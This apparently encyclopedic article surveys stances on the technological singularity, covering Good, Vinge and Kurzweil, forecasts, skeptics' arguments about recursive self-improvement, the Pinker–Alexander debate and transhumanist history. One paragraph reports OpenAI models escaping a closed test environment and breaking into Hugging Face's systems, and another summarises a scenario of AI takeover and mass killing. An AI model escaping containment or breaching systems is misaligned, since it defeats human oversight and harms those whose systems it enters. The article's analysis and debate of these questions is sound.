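# Attitudes toward the singularity: skeptics, accelerationists, passive watchers and relinquishment advocates

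## What is the singularity, and what do people disagree about?

The singularity, or technological singularity, is the predicted point at which superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) makes change too fast for people to foresee or control. The idea dates from the early decades of the digital computer, and for most of its history mainly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a few futurists discussed it. Most versions involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. Many also involve an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement makes the next one faster or larger.

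Some people doubt the singularity will happen, some want it to happen sooner, some expect it but do nothing, and some want humanity to give up the technology. They disagree about facts and values, but part of the disagreement arises because the main writers on the subject used the word "singularity" to mean different things.

### Three claims under one name

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have used the word first. His colleague Stan Ulam recalled him speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though von Neumann probably had ordinary technical progress in mind. The British statistician I. J. Good later proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines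 is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Good presented this as a goal rather than an alarm, opening his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century, and he expected it to be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

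In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing part. Vinge argued that the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. For him, the essence of the singularity was the arrival of greater-than-human minds, whether from computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He reasoned that animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Superhuman minds would be faster still, leaving humans roughly where animals are now. He concluded that prediction has a limit, past which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after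 2030.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted the singularity by extrapolation. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that technology, like biological evolution, uses the methods of each stage to build the next, so the pace of progress itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil estimated that this pace doubles about every ten years and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the rate doubles every decade, the first decade yields 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century. A smoothly rising curve gives a similar figure, about 14,800. The conclusion depends on the doubling time and on whether progress can be measured in years at all.

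Kurzweil's picture also ends differently. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a period in which people merge with their technology. In his account, growth stays finite throughout and looks like a rupture only to humans who have not enhanced themselves. Kurzweil thinks people today can already say meaningful things about what lies beyond the singularity.

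Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who belongs to the third camp himself, sorted these ideas into three schools, and gave each a core claim and a strong one:

- **Accelerating Change** (Kurzweil). Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form, change follows smooth curves, and forecasters can date future inventions with fair precision.
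- **Event Horizon** (Vinge). Minds smarter than human will make the future different in kind. In the strong form, nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence Explosion** (Good). Minds that can design better minds close a feedback loop. In the strong form, the loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

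The core claims support one another, but the strong ones contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction that the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. They are also assuming a steady pace, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

Yudkowsky compares runaway AI improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, *k*, is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself. If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten. If *k* is above 1, only physics limits the total. AI can therefore help build better AI without causing an intelligence explosion, since with a *k* of 0.9 the improvements add up to a large gain but eventually die out.

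These distinctions matter for any argument for or against the singularity. Evidence that chip progress is levelling off casts doubt on Kurzweil's dates but leaves Good's loop largely intact. Good's argument fails if *k* is below 1, though a great deal of change could still happen in that case.

Definitions of superintelligence vary too. Good's machine has to outperform any single person. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a much higher standard, describing an intelligence explosion that ends in systems far surpassing biological humanity as a whole. Vinge distinguished minds that think faster than humans from minds that think better, and doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

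### The four questions

People disagree about whether and when the singularity will happen, whether it would be good, whether anyone can change its course, and what should be done. The first three questions roughly follow John Danaher's *The Singularity* (2012), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, which treats each as a scale with many positions between yes and no. On the first, for instance, a person can believe that AI will never match humans, that it will match but not surpass them, or that it will surpass them, with or without an intelligence explosion.

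People who agree on the earlier questions can still disagree on the last one. Kurzweil often debated Bill Joy, a technologist who had argued in *Wired* for relinquishment, which means deliberately not developing a technology, or a defined part of it, because of its dangers. Kurzweil rejected relinquishment, but his forecast was nearly the same as Joy's, and he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the technology was feasible against people who thought the danger was a century away.

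The table gives the typical answer for each of four stances. Real people often mix them.

| Stance | Will it happen, and when? | Would it be good? | Can anyone change its course? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | No, or not soon, or not suddenly | Often sets the question aside | There is nothing to steer yet | Deal with the AI that exists |
| Accelerationist | Yes, and soon if nobody obstructs it | Yes, on the whole | Yes: people can speed it up or hold it back | Build faster, with fewer restraints |
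| Passive watcher | Yes, or quite possibly | Unsure, or divided | Perhaps, but "not me" | Nothing in particular; wait and adapt |
| Relinquishment advocate | It could, perhaps soon | No, or the danger is too great | Yes: people can decline to build it | Give up the technology, or the dangerous part of it |

A passive watcher may be as frightened of the singularity as a relinquishment advocate, but they disagree about whether action would make any difference. Vinge held that nobody could prevent the singularity, because if any country or company gave up an advance in automation, a rival would get it first. But he also compared the event to an avalanche, which small things set off, and thought that people could still influence how it happened by choosing the starting conditions.

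The rows also overlap because people can take an outcome seriously even if they think it unlikely. Danaher would take an intelligence explosion seriously if it had a 10 per cent chance of happening. Someone who gives it that chance is a skeptic by most standards, but could still favour expensive precautions.

A person's stance, meaning what they believe and want done, is separate from the group they belong to. Three groups matter most here: the general public, transhumanists (who hold that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits) and resistance groups, which organise to slow, stop or forbid the development of superhuman AI. Each group contains several stances, so transhumanists are not all accelerationists, resistance groups are not made up only of relinquishment advocates, and the public are not all passive watchers. A transhumanist can want superhuman AI and also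 fear that it will come too early. Members of the same resistance group may disagree about whether they want a permanent ban or a pause, which is a halt until some stated condition is met. A person's job doesn't determine their stance either. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology, writes in *Import AI 477* (2026) that the singularity has begun and that humanity will share in its benefits only with foresight and restraint.

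### From the margins to politics

The people using the word changed in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" in May. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both declared in July that it had arrived, and in August the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered it on 1 January. Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers the same at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok. They did not all mean the same thing. Clark meant that AI now speeds up science so much that humans will struggle to keep up, which is closer to Kurzweil's claim than to Good's, although he quoted Vinge for it. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was asked whether the moment had come and replied "No, and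 nor does Altman", since Altman's own forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. Still, those who said it had come could point to results. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, found some mathematicians asking whether there was any point in carrying on.

The other change was a public failure to contain AI. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI singularity explained*, by Shivam, reports that within the same fortnight more than 1,100 researchers at the leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing the most advanced AI, in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could follow. One of them, Leo Gao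 of OpenAI, said the reason was that no company is willing to stop on its own. Vinge had long ago made the same argument about rivals, but the signatories drew a political conclusion from it. If no company can stop alone, whether anyone can change the course of AI depends on states. By late November senators were calling for action on AI, according to *AI #196*, a review of the week's news by Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi).

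### When do forecasters expect it?

Few forecasters predict a date for the singularity itself. They predict dates for things that should precede or cause it, chiefly artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or beats people in all areas. The date depends heavily on which milestone they choose.

Kurzweil is an exception. Shivam reports that he expects human-level machine intelligence by around 2029 and the singularity, which he defines as the merging of human and machine intelligence, by around 2045. Altman's date of March 2028 is for a more modest milestone than either, AI that does a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research.

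Other forecasts pool many people's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) who forecast when AGI will arrive. They also forecast how AI will affect human society by 2040, a question the institute first asked in the summer of 2025 and has since asked again.

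The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. In late December 2025 the group pushed its dates back. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) gives the new medians as May 2031 for a system that develops software almost unaided and July 2034 for AI far beyond human intelligence, and explains that the new model accounts for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told followers that his own guess was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the project's leaders have since published updates that project a singularity fairly soon, so the December medians are best read as the group's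 view at the end of 2025.

In the autumn, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the gain. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop, and Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts the full version less than a year away. He also notes that the estimates could be wrong and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part a reader would most want to see. The doubled speed is good evidence that the loop exists, but it does not show that *k* is above 1.

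On the other side, Naam compared such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's charts had predicted. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, and Naam argues that real work is messier. Both sets of figures can be right, because METR's measure how fast the models improve, while Naam's measure how much of an actual job they can do unaided. Forecasters who give more weight to METR's figures will expect superintelligence much sooner than those who give more weight to Naam's.

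## Why do skeptics doubt that it will happen?

People often confuse doubt about the singularity with doubt about whether AI is dangerous. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan stood by the view that AI wiping out humanity is about as plausible as aliens doing so, yet he has argued that something like AGI may already exist. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects a sharp transition to runaway AI, but much of its case is that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, which could be true with or without a singularity.

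Doubt about the singularity itself used to be respectable expert opinion. In 2009 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and reported "overall skepticism" about it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the panel disapprovingly and likens skeptics to climate change deniers. The comparison is poor because, as he says himself, the evidence about superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about existing ones, since nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. He lists more than thirty objections to worrying about AI, but only a handful concern whether the singularity will happen.

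### Do exponential trends last?

Skeptics point out that every exponential trend eventually ends, and Kurzweil built his law of accelerating returns to meet that objection. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. But he argues that as one technology approaches its limits, researchers look harder for a replacement, which starts its own S-curve. The successive S-curves together look like one long exponential.

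Kurzweil's main example is the price of computing, which he traced through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, describes only the last of these. He also found that the time it took for computing power per dollar to double had shrunk from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at its end. He attributed this to the money and talent that a successful technology attracts.

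The argument works only if a sixth computing technology is ready when the fifth runs out, and a seventh after that. Five past successes are some evidence for this, but they are a small sample. Computing must also be typical of technology in general, and it isn't. Airliners, for example, cruise no faster today than they did in the 1960s.

Some skeptics appeal to physics instead. Processing information takes matter, and a civilisation spreading outwards at the speed of light could reach an amount of matter that grows only with the cube of time. Any exponential eventually overtakes a cube, so computing can't grow exponentially forever. This is correct but has little bearing on the present century. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^15. Even if engineers only ever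 reach a trillionth of a trillionth of Lloyd's limit, computing speed could still double nearly 40 times.

A more damaging criticism concerns Kurzweil's chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, which seems to show that the pace of change has been rising for billions of years.

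Critics replied that the choice of milestones produces the line. People divide the recent past more finely than the distant past, so the telephone and the computer get separate entries while a hundred million years of evolution may get one. If someone picks events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, the gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, which gives a straight line and an acceleration that converges on the present. Someone who chose milestones the same way in 1900 would have found an acceleration that converged on 1900.

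Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked milestones to suit his theory by pooling fifteen lists compiled by other people, which still showed change accelerating. This rebuts the charge, but all fifteen compilers may have divided recent history more finely than the distant past, which would make change appear to accelerate. Theodore Modis, a physicist whose data Kurzweil used, thought the record fitted an S-curve near its midpoint, in which case the pace of change should soon begin to fall.

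The claim that this century will bring 20,000 years of progress depends heavily on the milestones. Forecasts that extend trends in computing don't, and neither does Good's argument about machines that design better machines. To doubt Good's argument, a skeptic needs a reason to think that this cycle of improvement will slow and eventually stop.

### Research gets harder

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves granted that hardware might keep improving, but thought that software with human-level intelligence would require a scientific understanding of human thought. In their experience, the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

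Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than the finished brain looks, because it has to fit in the genome, which holds a modest amount of information. AI developers took a different route from the one the complexity brake applied to. Without the theory, they trained large networks on huge amounts of text, and the networks developed abilities that nobody had designed.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that accelerating growth sustained over many rounds is an extraordinary prediction, so the hypothesis needs correspondingly strong evidence. He then gives three reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times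 as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing produced roughly linear gains in performance. Finally, when a process has several parts, the part that improves most slowly eventually limits how fast the whole process can improve.

The usual reply is that a self-improving AI uses up ideas but also adds to the supply of researchers. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, a blogger's defence of the idea, claims that the amount of cognitive work AI can do has been growing hundreds of times faster than the amount humans can do. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that whether an explosion follows depends on whether self-improvement speeds up progress more than diminishing returns slow it down.

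In a simple model, each doubling of AI efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research effort as the one before, where *r* measures the returns to research. AI does all the research, so the effort available each month doubles whenever efficiency does. The time a doubling takes is the effort it needs divided by the effort available each month, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

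| *r* | Effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time taken, compared with the previous doubling | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 40 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 1,023 years |

With *r* at 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 41 months. Something outside the model would stop the process before then, but a great deal could happen first. With *r* at 0.5, AI still improves AI, but the fifth doubling takes 16 years. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is *r* = 1, which is comparable to *k* = 1 in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

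Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, including the explosive one. Thorstad therefore has to show that each doubling takes more than twice as much effort as the last, and the figures on chips don't show that. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more effort than the last, which puts *r* near 5. Chips are the standard example of diminishing returns, but their progress would be explosive if chips could do chip research and twice as many transistors meant twice as much research.

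Skeptics have a stronger argument here, because twice as many transistors don't mean twice as much research. The model assumes that research effort keeps pace with AI efficiency, but AI research also needs chips to run experiments, and a better program doesn't produce more chips. Suppose that doubling efficiency raises useful research effort by only 1.41 times, because the AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for results. Then even with *r* at 2, each doubling takes exactly as long as the last. If effort grows more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last. The dispute about the explosion is therefore largely about how much bottlenecks like these slow research.

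AI can progress rapidly without an intelligence explosion. World Commerce Review cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, mostly because companies have spent more on chips. Progress driven by spending can be very fast even with *r* well below 1, but it slows when spending slows.

### What is happening inside the AI companies?

Since 2026 the argument has had some data. METR (2026) summarized *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors that models how AI might speed up AI research. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean different things by it. Some, including Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that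 improves itself with no human help. On the loosest definition, all three rows of the table are recursive self-improvement, including the one that takes a thousand years, so someone who announces that it has begun may be claiming very little.

The economists ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They know least about how much improved models speed up the discovery of better methods. They consider several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and the chance that AI becomes good at research but not equally good at other things. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a good reason for skeptics to be less confident, but it is far from a forecast. The economists call their estimates for the model "very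 loose" and a first draft.

Anthropic has published the most quoted figures. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from writing all their own code, to copying snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before early 2025, and that each person produces about eight times as much code as before.

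The company reports these numbers about itself, and they measure only code, which is one part of research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the researcher's work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Even instantaneous coding would only double the overall speed. As Thorstad argues, the slowest part of a process limits the whole, so a company can automate most of its programming without coming close to an intelligence explosion.

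METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. This is harder for a skeptic to dismiss because it concerns the models rather than the code. But it only compares one period with another. In an explosion each doubling takes less time than the last, so, as the table shows, one speed-up could be the start of an explosion or a single jump. Naam reads the data from OpenAI and Google as showing that AI's ability to finish real tasks unaided grew far more slowly than the benchmarks suggested, which favours the single jump. If the messy work is the hard part of research, AI has sped up the hard part least.

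The columnist James Pethokoukis reaches the same conclusion. According to the subtitle of *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (2026), both the evidence for self-improvement and the bottlenecks are real. The AI companies could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and his co-authors listed facts about AI's effect on research that the companies could release but haven't.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

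The discussion so far has treated AI's ability as a number that can double, which Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks is a mistake. His disagreement with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, became the best-known debate of 2026 about the singularity.

On 20 September, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", apologised for any offence, and stood by his view that most scenarios in which AI destroys humanity are preposterous. His example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI so intent on making paperclips that it uses human bodies as raw material.

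Alexander replied with a letter on his blog that quotes the first of Pinker's four arguments, the one that matters most for the singularity. Pinker says that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power, which rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and ends in omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, is limited by what it knows, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

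Alexander answers that his case doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He points to *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues that "proves" no machine can be larger than a person. Size isn't a single quantity either, since a snake is long but not tall, yet a cruise ship is still clearly bigger than a person.

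Alexander also points to evidence that mental abilities go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the *g* factor, and researchers have found something like it in rats and other animals. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks as different as grammar and software engineering. Models that translate well also tend to write better sonnets and make better forecasts, often without special training. AI is still "spiky", far above the human level in some abilities and below it in others. But Alexander says that if all its abilities keep improving, even the weakest will eventually surpass ours.

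This seriously weakens the claim that intelligence is too many things for anyone to call one system smarter than another. It weakens the second half of Pinker's argument less, because a common factor shows that abilities rise together but doesn't show how high they can go. Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect that at any particular point, such as just below the human level. He is right that stopping there would be an odd coincidence. By the same reasoning, though, nobody has shown that the limit is far enough above the human level for an intelligence explosion.

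Tom Reed develops the point about observation and experiment in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He disputes the inference that once AI companies automate AI research, superintelligence in every field will follow shortly. Reed thinks that getting good at solving problems requires a supply of problems, which comes only from slow, laborious contact with the real world. An AI confined to a data centre might become superb at AI research but stay ignorant of everything its training tasks leave out. To become good at everything, it would have to go out and work, which would be slow and expensive.

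How much the need for real-world testing slows progress depends on the field. A machine can set itself mathematics problems and check the answers inside a data centre, but it can't learn there how a new drug affects patients over five years. The argument seems right about drugs, but it leaves open a fast and lopsided takeoff in mathematics and programming. The political writer Richard Hanania has argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in any case, and he credits an email exchange with Pinker for shaping his thinking.

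Pinker also objects that believers start from a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another", according to the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Arithmetic supports this objection, since five steps that each have an 80 per cent chance of being true have only a 33 per cent chance of all being true, and ten such steps have an 11 per cent chance. But this calculation applies only if the steps are independent and all of them are necessary. The case for superhuman AI alone needs few steps, and several routes could lead there, so the objection is stronger against a detailed story such as *AI 2027*.

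In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his long reply of 23 November, Pinker (2026) attacks that story. He opens with its darker ending, in which an AI spends months covering the land in factories and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He notes that its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that 2027 was then six weeks away. The jab is a little unfair, because in the story the AI takes off in 2027 and the killing comes three years later. Alexander puts the probability of human extinction between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker as calling these probabilities "moods with decimal points".

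The two men agree more than the tone of the letters suggests. Robbins, in a satirical but careful reading, observes that both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it without banning it. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously and has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report of his September letter.

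### Are present methods a dead end?

Someone can accept everything Alexander says about intelligence and still think the AI industry is building the wrong kind of machine. The best-known proponent of this view is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta. He argues that language models learn from text, which leaves out most of what a small child or a cat learns about the physical world by watching and acting in it. He thinks a system without that knowledge can't predict what its actions will do, so it can't really plan.

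LeCun has also argued that these models must go wrong in long answers. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. If each has a 1 per cent chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of 100 words stays on course 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 words almost never does. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on the errors being irrecoverable. Current systems often write thousands of words of working before they answer, noticing and fixing mistakes as they go. They complete longer tasks than the calculation implies they could.

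Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks find patterns without understanding them, and that reliable reasoning requires combining these networks with older AI methods that manipulate explicit symbols. That year, Marcus and Steven Pinker took part in a long email exchange about GPT-3. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) recalled that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

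One of the blunders Marcus had noticed was that the model couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 came out the following March and could do the sum. In 2023, by Alexander's account, Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially and pointed out that models couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and in the evening had been alive in the afternoon. Later models could do this too.

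Marcus has claimed vindication because the best systems no longer rely on a language model alone. They also write and run programs, which manipulate symbols as he recommended. He has a point about how the systems work, but this doesn't support the argument that AI has hit a wall, since companies overcame the limitation by adding symbol manipulation.

Another technical objection concerns reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding it for success. In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown relays the argument of a blogger who knows the field: the method works very well in games, where the possible situations and moves are limited, but would need impossible amounts of data in anything as large and varied as the real world. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to make language models much better at mathematics and programming, where, as in games, a computer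 can often check the answer. The objection underestimated how widely the method would work, but it fits fairly well with where AI has advanced fastest.

Checking results can be slow, even in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said in November that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. The claim was still unverified at the time of the report.

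If LeCun is right, the singularity will come later and from systems other than language models. He works on such alternatives and expects them to reach human-level intelligence one day. His argument does not imply that superhuman AI is impossible.

### How quickly does the world change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a case for doubt that doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They separate four steps that forecasters tend to merge: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start to use the products, and whole industries reorganise around them. Each step has its own speed, and the last is slow because people have to change laws, habits and organisations.

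Some skeptics expect AI to spread slowly, as electric power did. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came some forty years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill, and often should be. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked good in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when hospitals used it.

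The evidence since then fits this picture fairly well. The economist Noah Smith thinks that AGI or superintelligence, whatever one calls it, "is certainly here", but on his blog, Noahpinion, he finds the world much the same apart from things like the boom in data centres. Pethokoukis defines the singularity as economic growth so fast that ordinary economics can no longer explain it. By that definition, even a machine that outdid every scientist alive would not bring about the singularity until its results reached the economy.

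Believers in an intelligence explosion have a strong reply: AI can speed up AI research without being adopted by the rest of the world. An AI company can use its own tools the day they work, without satisfying a regulator or rebuilding a factory. Electricity is no guide here, because dynamos didn't design better dynamos. If AI does speed up research inside these companies, superintelligence could arrive while hospitals and law firms are still running pilot projects.

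Slow adoption can hold back the explosion only if AI must learn from the outside world to keep improving, as Reed claims. If he is right, every hospital that takes five years to trust an AI system also delays the AI that would have learned from working there. Otherwise, Narayanan and Kapoor have described only how long society takes to absorb AI, and AI may keep improving in the meantime.

### Which predictions have failed?

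Skeptics have done worst when they named something that AI couldn't do. The argument about counting trophies held up for less than a year. Yampolskiy's 2021 list includes the objection that AI can't generate novel plans, which is hard to maintain now that OpenAI has released hundreds of papers on open mathematical problems. Alexander credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, only four years after the trophy argument. Anyone who now says that AI will never manage a particular mental task should expect to be proved wrong too.

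Skeptics have been more accurate about pace and consequences. Nobody has yet shown that AI can improve AI in a self-sustaining way, and the doubts about experiments, chips and real-world learning remain reasonable. As Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, daily life has changed far less than most people would have expected from the machines' abilities, although a year and a half is a short time to test a claim about decades.

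## Why do transhumanists welcome it, and why do some hold back?

Transhumanists want people to live longer, stay healthier and think better than evolution allows, and someone can want all that without expecting a singularity. Ordinary medicine might achieve these goals slowly, but superhuman AI appeals to transhumanists because it might achieve them in time for people alive now, if machines can do science much faster than humans. Transhumanists disagree about how much danger that chance is worth, and some think the singularity is the wrong thing to hope for.

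### From the Extropians to the singularitarians

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but today's movement owes more to a group of Californians who called themselves Extropians. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, the philosopher Max More launched the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. An email list followed in 1991 and conferences in 1992. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. A cover story in The Observer (1995) described the Extropians' mixture of free-market economics, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), along with a special handshake and a custom of taking upbeat new names, as More had done when he changed his surname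 from O'Connor.

Histories of the movement usually credit the word "singularitarian" to Mark Plus, whom The Observer named as a notable Extropian. In 1991 he used it for anyone who believed in the idea of a singularity. The word took a while to become established. When More (2001) compiled a list of Extropian words, he mentioned "singularitarian" as an obvious one that he hadn't yet added.

By then the meaning had changed. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which defined a singularitarian as someone who works to bring the singularity about. He also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that year, though he soon became more concerned with making superintelligence safe than with creating it quickly. Unlike a believer in Mark Plus's sense, who could just wait for the singularity, an activist had to think that people's efforts would affect when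 it came or how well it went.

Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller brought the idea to a much larger audience and loosened the definition again. He defines a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, which would include people who are terrified of it.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 as a more academic and politically mixed alternative to the Extropians. It renamed itself Humanity+ about ten years later. E/acc, the online accelerationist movement that began in 2022, is in some ways a successor to the Extropians, with a similar enthusiasm for markets and speed. Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the dangers of AI a respectable academic subject, has recently written the most detailed transhumanist argument about timing.

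### What do they hope to gain?

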